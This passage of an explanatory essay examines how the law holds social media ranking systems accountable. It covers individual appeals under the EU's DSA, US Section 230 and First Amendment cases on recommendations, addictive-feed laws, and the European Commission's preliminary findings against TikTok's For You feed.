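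Other users may find it hard to repeat Mekić's success. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that disappearance from search is relatively easy to demonstrate. If X had only lowered the scores of Mekić's posts, he would have had to prove a restriction he could not observe.

Mekić also sued for access to his data. In April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. X must pay €4,000 for each day it fails to comply, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

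Damages can be much higher than $1.87. Leerssen mentions that the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won €27,279 from Meta under data protection law for hidden restrictions that predated the DSA. According to the legal newsletter IRIS, even in that case the two sides disagreed about how long the restrictions had lasted. Meta said it had lifted them by the end of 2021, while Vandendriessche cited his page's average reach to argue that they had continued.

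### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board, a court-like body, before the DSA existed, and the Board began taking cases in 2020. Its members include lawyers, academics and journalists, and Meta funds it through a trust. After using Meta's own appeal process, users can appeal to the Board if Meta removed their post or refused to remove a post they reported. The Board chooses a small number of these appeals to hear, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law.

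The Board can't order Meta to change its ranking models or weights, and users can't ask it to find out why a post had so few viewers. The Board can recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but may reject. Meta can also ask it for advice on a wider practice. In 2022, for example, the Board published an opinion on "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta could remove them.

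Despite its limits, this kind of procedure can give a wronged person a remedy. Data on Facebook's average accuracy would not have restored the Czech photographer's picture. Published decisions also help people outside the dispute. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, and the Oversight Board explains its rulings at length. If X hides someone else's account, that person can cite the Amsterdam judge's answer to the argument that Article 17 covers only specific posts.

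### Sixty permitted videos

An appeal has to challenge a particular decision, but some harm from ranking doesn't come from any single decision. Suppose a 15-year-old watches 200 videos in a week, and 60 of them are about losing weight. Those 60 show recipes, workouts and before-and-after pictures, and each follows the platform's rules. If 3% of all available videos are about losing weight, a random selection of 200 would include about six.

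She can report all 60 videos. A careful moderator would check each one and correctly reject the report, and an outside body would agree. Her complaint is about the number of videos, but she can only report them one at a time. Even if the platform removed one, the system would probably show her another like it. The creators have no reason to appeal, since the system brought them viewers.

The platform could limit dieting videos to, say, 20 in every 200 it shows her. But the 21st video might be milder than the first, and it would be acceptable in her brother's feed. Its creator has done nothing wrong, so the platform would have to change how it selects videos for her.

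It is also uncertain whether the 60 videos harm her. That depends on her health and what else she watches, and a moderator can't tell by looking at any of the videos. Researchers would need to compare the feeds and health of many teenagers to find out.

### A 3% loss that no author can see

Suppose a ranking system scores posts by one group, such as speakers of a regional language, 3% lower than equivalent posts by other people. Assume these posts also lose 3% of their reach on average, or 30 impressions on a post that would otherwise get 1,000. Reach already varies from post to post, with a standard deviation of 2,000 impressions, because a few posts spread very widely.

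| | One author | All 10,000 authors in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in a year | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Impressions lost | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Average loss per post | 30 | 30 |
| Standard error of the average | 200 | 2 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an average. Here it is 2,000 divided by the square root of the number of posts. Chance could easily raise or lower one author's average by 200 impressions, so she cannot notice a loss of 30. For the whole group, the loss is 15 times the standard error. If someone compared the group's million posts with a million similar posts by other authors, the difference would still be more than ten times its standard error.

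The comparison works only if the posts are similar. The group's posts might reach fewer people because fewer people read their language. Only the platform could rule this out, by correcting the scores of a random half of the group's posts. If an author somehow discovered the problem and won an appeal about one post, the platform could correct that post's score and leave the other 999,999 as they were.

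### Why ordinary ranking gives no notice

If the 3% reduction arose because the model had learned that posts in the regional language get fewer replies, the platform would not have restricted any post for being illegal or breaking its terms. It would therefore not have to give the authors a statement of reasons under Article 17, and they would have no decision to appeal under Article 20.

Requiring notice of every low rank would be unworkable. If X chose 35 posts from 3,000 candidates, a single visit would produce 2,965 notices.

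But the line between a restriction and ordinary ranking is not always clear, and companies can influence which side a reduction falls on. If a platform has a published rule that it demotes borderline posts, an author can argue that it owes her reasons, but if it builds the same reduction into a personalised model, it can describe the result as ordinary ranking. Meta's switch to personalised ranking for borderline posts may have produced better feeds, but it made it harder to say which authors should get an explanation. The same uncertainty affects political content. Leerssen notes that in 2024 the Commission was investigating whether Meta had complied with Article 17 when it demoted such content.

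### Individual cases and the system behind them

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2023), the legal scholar evelyn douek argues that lawmakers rely too much on individual appeals. She says most people imagine content moderation as a kind of court, in which a hierarchy of moderators applies written rules to one post after another, and this leads lawmakers to give users a review after each decision. She calls that picture "misleading and incomplete". In her view, moderation is a huge, constantly changing system, and the most important choices come "upstream of any individual case". She wants the law to address those choices directly. According to Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, she looks to administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, instead of to courts.

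An invented example illustrates her argument. Suppose a classifier demotes a million posts a month, and 100,000 of those demotions are mistakes. If 5% of the wronged authors appeal and all of them win, appeals correct 5,000 mistakes. If the company instead halved the mistakes by making the classifier more cautious, it would spare 50,000 authors, most of whom would never have appealed. It would also let more harmful posts through. Someone has to weigh that harm against the benefit of fewer mistakes, which is hard to do in an appeal about one post.

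Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that it is not enough to call some things "systemic" and others not. She writes that a systems approach covers "both the ocean and the wave". On that view, individual cases are part of the system and deserve attention too.

A review of the whole system can neglect individuals. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported that its moderation software had a precision of 96% in late 2025, meaning that 96% of the items it flagged broke a rule. A regulator might find this acceptable, but it would still mean 40,000 mistakes for every million items flagged. Without a right to appeal, the people who posted those items would have no remedy, however carefully the regulator had examined the average.

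Individual cases can also reveal faults in the system. digiQ, a Slovak organisation, brought disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up, most of it in Slovak. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platforms in 84% of the disputes it could review, and shared examples with the Commission as evidence that platforms were missing such posts. But complaints reveal only the problems that people notice. Other users discovered that Mekić had disappeared from search because they looked for him. A 3% loss of reach would produce no complaints, and the teenager's feed would appear in the records only as 60 correctly rejected reports.

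## Whether a recommendation is the platform's own act in United States law

The teenager whose reports about 60 dieting videos all failed could try suing the platform. In the United States, her lawyers would first face Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The victim could, however, sue a newspaper that printed the same accusation in a reader's letter.

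Congress wrote Section 230 ten years before Facebook's News Feed, in response to a state court that had held the operator of a message board liable for its users' defamatory posts. When a user posts a dieting video, it is the platform that decides to put it at the top of a particular girl's feed. Courts have treated that decision as publishing someone else's speech, as the platform's own speech, and as the design of a product. Which of these views a court adopts often determines whether a case reaches a jury.

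Most of the rulings came before trial. At that stage judges assume the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether the law would allow the claim, so these rulings establish little about what any feed did.

### Publishing other people's posts

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), relatives of people killed in Hamas attacks in Israel argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook. It reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show and to whom, and that using software to decide separately for each reader is still publishing.

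The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) arose from a suit by the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor. In 2015 a white supremacist, Dylann Roof, killed Pinckney and eight other people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. She argued that Facebook's design had radicalised Roof, and she sued for negligence and for a defective product, not over any particular post.

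The majority reasoned that she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without also showing that it "prioritizes the dissemination of one type of content over another", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*. It considered that a complaint about publishing. According to Meta's brief to the Supreme Court (2025), the judges also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law, so she would have lost even without Section 230.

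Judge Allison Jones Rushing partly dissented. She considered a suggestion to join a group or connect with another user to be Facebook's own speech, according to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*. The distinction is reasonable, since no user writes the words "you might like this group". The majority replied that the complaint did not allege that Facebook had recommended a specific hate group to Roof. In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended the lawsuit without endorsing either view.

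The Supreme Court had avoided the same question in 2023, in two cases brought by relatives of people killed in Islamic State attacks. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it ruled that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided an attack in Istanbul merely by running services that recommended the group's posts in the same way as any others. *Gonzalez v. Google*, about an attack in Paris, raised whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but the justices did not decide this because the claim seemed likely to fail for the same reason as in *Taamneh*. *Taamneh* concerned a federal law on terrorism, so it did not determine what a platform owes its users under state law on negligence or defective products.

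### The platform's own speech

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She died after trying it. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading and knew its algorithm was recommending such videos to children. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

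The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) had decided eight weeks earlier. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The companies objected under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts, much like a newspaper choosing its opinion pieces or a parade's organisers choosing who marches. A state may not change that selection just because it wants a better balance of views.

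The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 covers only information provided by "another" and that, under *Moody*, a feed that reflects a platform's editorial judgement is the platform's own expression. It added that TikTok had conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was like those in *Moody*. The court therefore concluded that TikTok's recommendation to Nylah was its own speech and that Section 230 did not apply. It acknowledged that its decision might depart from the views of other appeals courts, including the one that decided *Force*.

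In a footnote, the judges suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* objects that search results are also other people's posts curated by an algorithm, so the same reasoning should apply. Answering a request is morally different from showing a child something she never asked for, but that difference concerns what the platform did with the video, not whose speech it was.

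Judge Paul Matey reached a similar result without relying on *Moody*. In his view, Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting the videos but not for recommending ones it knew could be harmful. This approach fits the facts of the case better because it depends on what TikTok knew, but it would help a plaintiff much less if the platform had never noticed the video.

McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, criticized the decision but agreed that the lawsuit should go ahead. Reason Foundation, in its brief against the ruling, *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, thought it improbable that the Supreme Court had implicitly settled in *Moody* a question it had declined to answer in *Gonzalez*. It also warned that platforms would respond to the ruling with less useful curation and more censorship.

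### Whether a platform can have both protections

Under *Anderson*, if ranking is a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it from regulation, but Section 230 may no longer protect the platform from lawsuits over it. Justice Clarence Thomas had complained in another case that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

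The consequences of each classification are roughly these:

| How a court describes ranking | Does Section 230 block the lawsuit? | Does the First Amendment protect the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's posts | Yes | Probably, if it reflects editorial judgement |
| The platform's own speech | No, according to *Anderson* | Yes, though protection is not absolute |
| Designing a product | Often no | Disputed, and many trial judges have doubted it |

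In July 2025, a New York appeals court ruled that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect social media companies from lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority wrote that the two protections "are not mutually exclusive" and that "under no circumstances" would the companies have neither (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The newspaper example supports the first part of that view. An editor who chooses a reader's letter expresses the paper's judgement, but the words are still the reader's. The law traditionally held the paper liable for those words too. Congress removed that liability for online services in Section 230, and could do so without denying that they make editorial choices. *Moody* therefore doesn't require the result in *Anderson*.

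A defender of *Anderson* could reply that a recommendation adds a message that no user provided, roughly "this will interest you". But the same message attached to a video about kittens would not have harmed Nylah. Her mother's claim depends on the combination of the message and the video, and it is unclear how Section 230 applies to that combination.

A company that loses Section 230 protection is not automatically liable. Nylah's mother would still have to prove that TikTok was at fault and caused her daughter's death, and TikTok could raise the First Amendment as a defence.

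### Designing a product

Product liability law lets people sue over a badly designed product, such as a car with weak brakes. Lawyers have used this law to turn complaints about posts into complaints about the design of feeds. A teenager's complaint that "TikTok showed me 60 dieting videos" might become "TikTok built a feed that learns what holds a child's attention, never ends, and has no effective time limit". The facts are the same, but in the second version the teenager does not ask a court to condemn any video.

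Nylah Anderson's mother had already partly taken this approach by alleging that TikTok's algorithm was defectively designed because it promoted the challenge. Later lawsuits over social media addiction went further by focusing on features such as endless scrolling, which could harm users regardless of what they watched.

Zhao's *TikTok After Moody* describes two jury verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. In a case brought by New Mexico, a jury found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors, and held Meta liable for $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a case brought by a young woman who said they had harmed her mental health when she was a child. The jury awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The Los Angeles trial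 was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth.

Meta argued that Section 230 should have blocked the Los Angeles claim because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. The judge rejected this argument in June because the verdict was based on design features. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeal matters more than the $6 million verdict because a higher court could still accept Meta's argument and undermine many similar claims.

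Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that about 2,400 other addiction lawsuits are going ahead in federal court. Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, to stop claims against it before trial, citing Section 230. On August 10, 2026, the judges ruled that the appeal was premature. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, they described Section 230 as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. They did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features in dispute.

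Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before a court dismisses them. Meta can afford this, but a small forum can't, so it may remove lawful posts or settle a weak claim.

Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state in the summer of 2026. TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before trial, according to Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*. Alabama could get up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach settlements. For teenagers in the state, TikTok agreed to:

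- offer a feed that is not personalised;
- limit use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m.;
- prompt a break after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use;
- make accounts private by default and bar filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.

The time limits will probably have more effect than the alternative feed, since few people change default settings. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether TikTok's ranking was speech, publishing or design.

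### Whether a feed can be faulty apart from its posts

The Buffalo lawsuits tested how far a design claim can go. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket. Survivors and relatives argued that social media companies had helped radicalise him by building platforms that promoted extreme content and encouraged compulsive use. New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

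The majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit for lack of causation, without deciding whether Section 230 covers their ranking. It found that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of the design of their platforms. The claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed because the complaints did not specify those platforms' addictive features. In a footnote, the judges limited their conclusion on causation to the unusual facts of the case, where the features had allegedly harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs directly.

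Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design. She also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). But she noted that the plaintiffs accepted the racist content as a necessary link between the platforms and the killings.

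One way to test a design claim is to imagine the same feature with different posts. If the gunman had scrolled for just as long through cooking videos, he might have lost sleep, but there is no reason to think he would have attacked a supermarket. A girl who stays up until 3 a.m. because the feed never ends may be exhausted whether she watches dieting or baking videos, but if she develops an eating disorder, the subject probably matters a great deal.

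This makes claims about endless scrolling stronger than claims about ranking. A company can add a stopping point without reordering any posts, but changing the ranking changes which posts people see, so it is hard to call a ranking dangerous without mentioning what it ranked. Even endless scrolling depends on content to some extent, since few people would stay up watching dull videos.

The objection does not defeat every claim about ranking. Suppose a feed gives a child more of whatever she watches, with no limit on repetition. That could be a fault whether the videos are about dieting, gambling or violence, and the company could fix it by limiting how much of her feed covers any one subject. She would still need evidence about the videos to prove harm, but she would not be asking the company to take a view on dieting. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning might block even this claim, while the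 Los Angeles judge's distinction between design and content is more favorable to it.

### State laws on addictive feeds

Some states have regulated the feeds directly. California's SB 976, signed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from their past behaviour. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day. New York passed a similar law the same year. Section 230 matters less here than the First Amendment, because the companies argue that the state is restricting their speech.

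*Moody* did not rule out such laws. In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any content standards set by the platform. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused a request by NetChoice, a trade association, to block California's restrictions on feeds. The judges would not let the association argue on behalf of all its members that feeds are expressive, because that depends on how each feed's algorithm works. They did block a separate rule on hiding like counts from minors.

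Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to suspend the law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He accepted that deciding to ban self-harm content expresses a value judgement, but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

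*Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Masnick, 2026) criticises a ruling that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. Platforms often use ranking to enforce their content standards, so the line between moderation and personalisation is less clear than Davila's example suggests. For example, a system that only reflected users' behaviour would have kept counting angry reactions, but Facebook stopped, partly because of their link with misinformation.

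State trial judges have used the same footnote against TikTok. Zhao, a student at Harvard Law School, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's attempts to have their cases dismissed, though some judges relied on other grounds. Zhao proposes asking whether the system ranks videos by their own features, such as subject or length, or only by how people have interacted with them. If it uses only interactions, Zhao argues, the engineers have no view about the videos for the system to express. The Illinois complaint alleges that TikTok's system works this way.

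That allegation may not hold up at trial. TikTok has said that it uses captions and hashtags, and its standards keep many videos out of For You. In *Anderson*, it accepted that the algorithm described in the case did not respond solely to users' behaviour. Zhao notes that douek and another legal scholar, Genevieve Lakier, think the number of algorithms that fit the footnote is "probably close to nil".

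Another scholar, Jack Balkin, makes the more basic objection that people chose to maximise engagement and programmed the system to do it. Zhao answers that if a wish to show relevant posts counts as a message, even a chronological feed would be protected speech. This is a good reply to the claim that any useful ordering is expressive, but it is weaker against a system like X's, where people adjust the weights to get a different mix of posts.

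California has since passed another law, AB 1709, which prohibits addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over it on November 4, 2026, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. To show that their feeds are expressive, the companies may have to present evidence of how much their own judgement shapes the ranking. A parent suing under *Anderson* could use that evidence to argue that a recommendation was the company's own speech.

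## Accountability for the ranking system as a whole

A parent who sues TikTok in the United States has to prove that its feed injured her own child. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harm that their systems could cause across all their users, even if nobody has complained. These duties cover "foreseeable" harm, so a regulator can act without first identifying someone who was injured.

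### What the DSA requires

Article 27 requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, platforms must name the most significant criteria in plain language and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them directly from the feed.

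According to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, platforms don't have to disclose every parameter. X could tell users that replies count for more than likes without disclosing the weights. Users then still couldn't tell whether post A or post B from the earlier example comes first.

The other duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk.

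The assessment must also cover regional and linguistic differences, so a platform should look for problems such as the hypothetical 3% loss of reach for posts in a regional language. But the article doesn't prescribe a test, and a company that never compares those posts with others won't find a loss to report.

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks they find, while considering the effect on rights such as freedom of expression. Its examples include testing and adapting recommender systems. For the teenager whose feed contained 60 permitted dieting videos, a platform could change the weights or limit repetition without deciding that any video broke a rule.

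Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

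Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos in a country can meet this requirement. The personalised feed can remain the default.

Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to platforms' data. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show they need the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, describes this access as a further check, in addition to risk assessments and audits, and as a resource for auditors.

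### The Commission's case against TikTok

TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, and has since issued several sets of preliminary findings. These are formal accusations the company can answer before the Commission decides.

In preliminary findings on February 6, 2026, the European Commission alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to the Commission, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

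The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards ineffective because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

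On November 6, 2026, the European Commission addressed the ranking itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns the feed's "rabbit hole effect", especially with videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The alleged harm comes from repetition, as it does for the teenager with 60 dieting videos.

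The Commission again made separate allegations about assessment and mitigation. It said TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own reports but had not properly analysed them. It also said TikTok's tools for escaping a rabbit hole do not work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem through repetition. Isola (2026) found in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok does not state in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates. The limit matters because a rule against showing two dieting videos in a row would still allow 100 of them in a feed of 200, so the teenager could receive all 60 without the system breaking the rule.

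### What it would mean to ignore viewing time

The Commission's press release, IP/26/2361, gives examples of changes to TikTok's For You feed. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission asks TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, test the algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations.

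The last change would alter the relevance score directly. TikTok's simplified formula from 2021 added up predicted likes, comments and viewing time, each multiplied by a value. Suppose a like is worth 10 points and a second of viewing 0.05 points, and ignore everything else. All numbers are invented:

| Video | Chance of a like | Expected viewing time | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
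|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 2% | 30 seconds | 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Music | 8% | 12 seconds | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.8 |

The dieting video ranks first only because the user is likely to keep watching it. If the ranking ignored viewing time, the music video would rank first. That change would help someone who can't stop watching videos she would never ask for, but it would do less for someone who likes every dieting video she sees, because her likes would still raise their scores.

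A recommender system that ignored viewing time would have much less information about most people, because they rarely press anything, and it might show them duller videos. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 because counting clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails. That problem is smaller on TikTok, where the next video plays without a click, but creators might start begging for likes if TikTok ignored viewing time.

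### Where the case stands

TikTok said the November findings contained "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how its platform works, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A European Commission (2026) roundup on November 30 still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach".

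Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Martin reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and examined some 20,000 videos, advised by mental health specialists and people who know how such systems are designed. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't adapt to them. One official described chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos. Published audits with bots only partly support this, since TikTok narrowed the bots' feeds towards some subjects but not others.

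Officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere against the engagement-based ranking of a major social network. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from using engagement signals alone to choose what children see.

### British, Australian and Chinese rules

The UK's Online Safety Act also regulates children's feeds, but mainly by type of content. Under codes from the regulator, Ofcom, that took effect in July 2025, services whose recommenders pose a risk to children should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also make other harmful content, such as violent or bullying posts, less prominent. Children must be able to tell the system that they don't want to see something. Ofcom can fine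 a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

These rules are easier to check than a duty to prevent rabbit holes, because an inspector can open a child's account and look for content that should not be there. But a feed of 60 healthy recipes might pass the inspection, because no single recipe promotes an eating disorder.

Australia's government published a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill on September 8, 2026. Platforms would have to show users a pop-up offering to switch off the algorithm, and users who accepted would see only content from friends and accounts they follow. Companies that refused to comply could be fined up to A$109 million, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The bill would also require digital services to protect under-18s from content related to eating disorders, misogyny and bullying. It was still a draft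 for consultation when Scimex collected expert reactions in *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026). Public health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomed the bill as a way to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims.

Most of the experts in Pearlman's article would have preferred the algorithm to be off unless a user turns it on. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering, worried that people would leave it on out of inertia and wanted an independent body to oversee the option. Ellese Ferdinands, a social media specialist, expected platforms to look for ways around the law, as analysts say they did in the EU by making the alternative feed hard to find.

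Ferdinands was still confident that many people would opt out. Fewer than 1% of users turned on Meta's setting to hide like counts, which suggests otherwise, but that setting was buried, whereas a pop-up requires people to choose. A bigger limitation is that opting out does not undo what the algorithm has already changed. A teenager who follows thirty dieting accounts that the For You feed introduced to her would still see their videos.

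China introduced its rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system has attached to them, and may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The same rules that protect users from compulsive feeds also require companies to promote mainstream values, which in practice lets the government influence what people see and control political speech.

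### What can prove a systemic claim

The evidence the Commission needs depends on what it accuses TikTok of. It can start with TikTok's own report if the accusation is that TikTok assessed a risk badly. It needs to know what users see to show that dispersion doesn't work. Showing that the feed makes teenagers ill is much harder, because the Commission would have to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the teenagers' own interests and problems.

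Automated accounts can show how the system responds to a particular history. Investigators can give two accounts the same history, press "not interested" on one of them and compare the feeds. The Commission officials said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which is plausible for this kind of test. They could not have predicted the result from published code without the trained model. But automated accounts can't show whether a feed contributes to harms such as eating disorders, and the histories that investigators choose may be rare among real users.

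Real users can donate data by downloading their viewing history or installing software that records their feeds. However, the people at greatest risk may be few and unlikely to volunteer. If one TikTok user in 200 had a feed as repetitive as the teenager's, that would be 850,000 people in the EU, but a random sample of 1,000 users would include only about five of them, too few to draw many conclusions about their health. A viewing history also doesn't show which other videos the system could have recommended.

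Platforms can measure a safeguard's effect by giving it to some users at random and withholding it from others. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the safeguard. TikTok apparently ran something close to this experiment. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which Martin cites, the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

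A comparison of the two groups could show how much the changes reduced repetition on average, but not whether they would have saved him. The case also raises a moral problem, because a company needs a control group to find out whether a safeguard works, and that group goes without it. Once the company has good reason to think the safeguard works, it should stop withholding it. The company also decides what to test, for how long, and what to publish, which limits what outsiders can learn. Some effects take longer to appear than a typical test lasts, as Facebook found when it removed its penalty for clickbait.

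Internal documents can reveal what a company knew. Facebook's documents showed that its staff had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news long before the company stopped ranking posts higher for getting such reactions. But a single memo may reflect only one employee's worry, and documents can't show what the company never measured. If TikTok ignored night-time use when it assessed compulsive behaviour, as the Commission alleges, its files may reveal the omission without showing its consequences.

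These kinds of evidence are more convincing together. If bots receive a repetitive feed, donated histories show that real teenagers do too, and a company experiment finds that a safeguard reduces the repetition, the company can't easily blame the test accounts or the teenagers' choices. Some of this work requires platforms to cooperate with researchers. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding* lists this as part of the same investigation.

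### The two forms of accountability compared

| | One post or account | The ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | An item decision, such as a removal or demotion | Systemic curation, the pattern across many posts and users |
| Standard | Whether the post broke a law or a rule, and whether the platform gave proper reasons | Whether the company diligently assessed foreseeable risks and took reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
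| Evidence | The post, the rule and the platform's explanation | Bots, donated data, experiments and internal documents |
| Who can complain | The author, or a person who reported the post | Users and organisations can alert a regulator, which decides whether to investigate |
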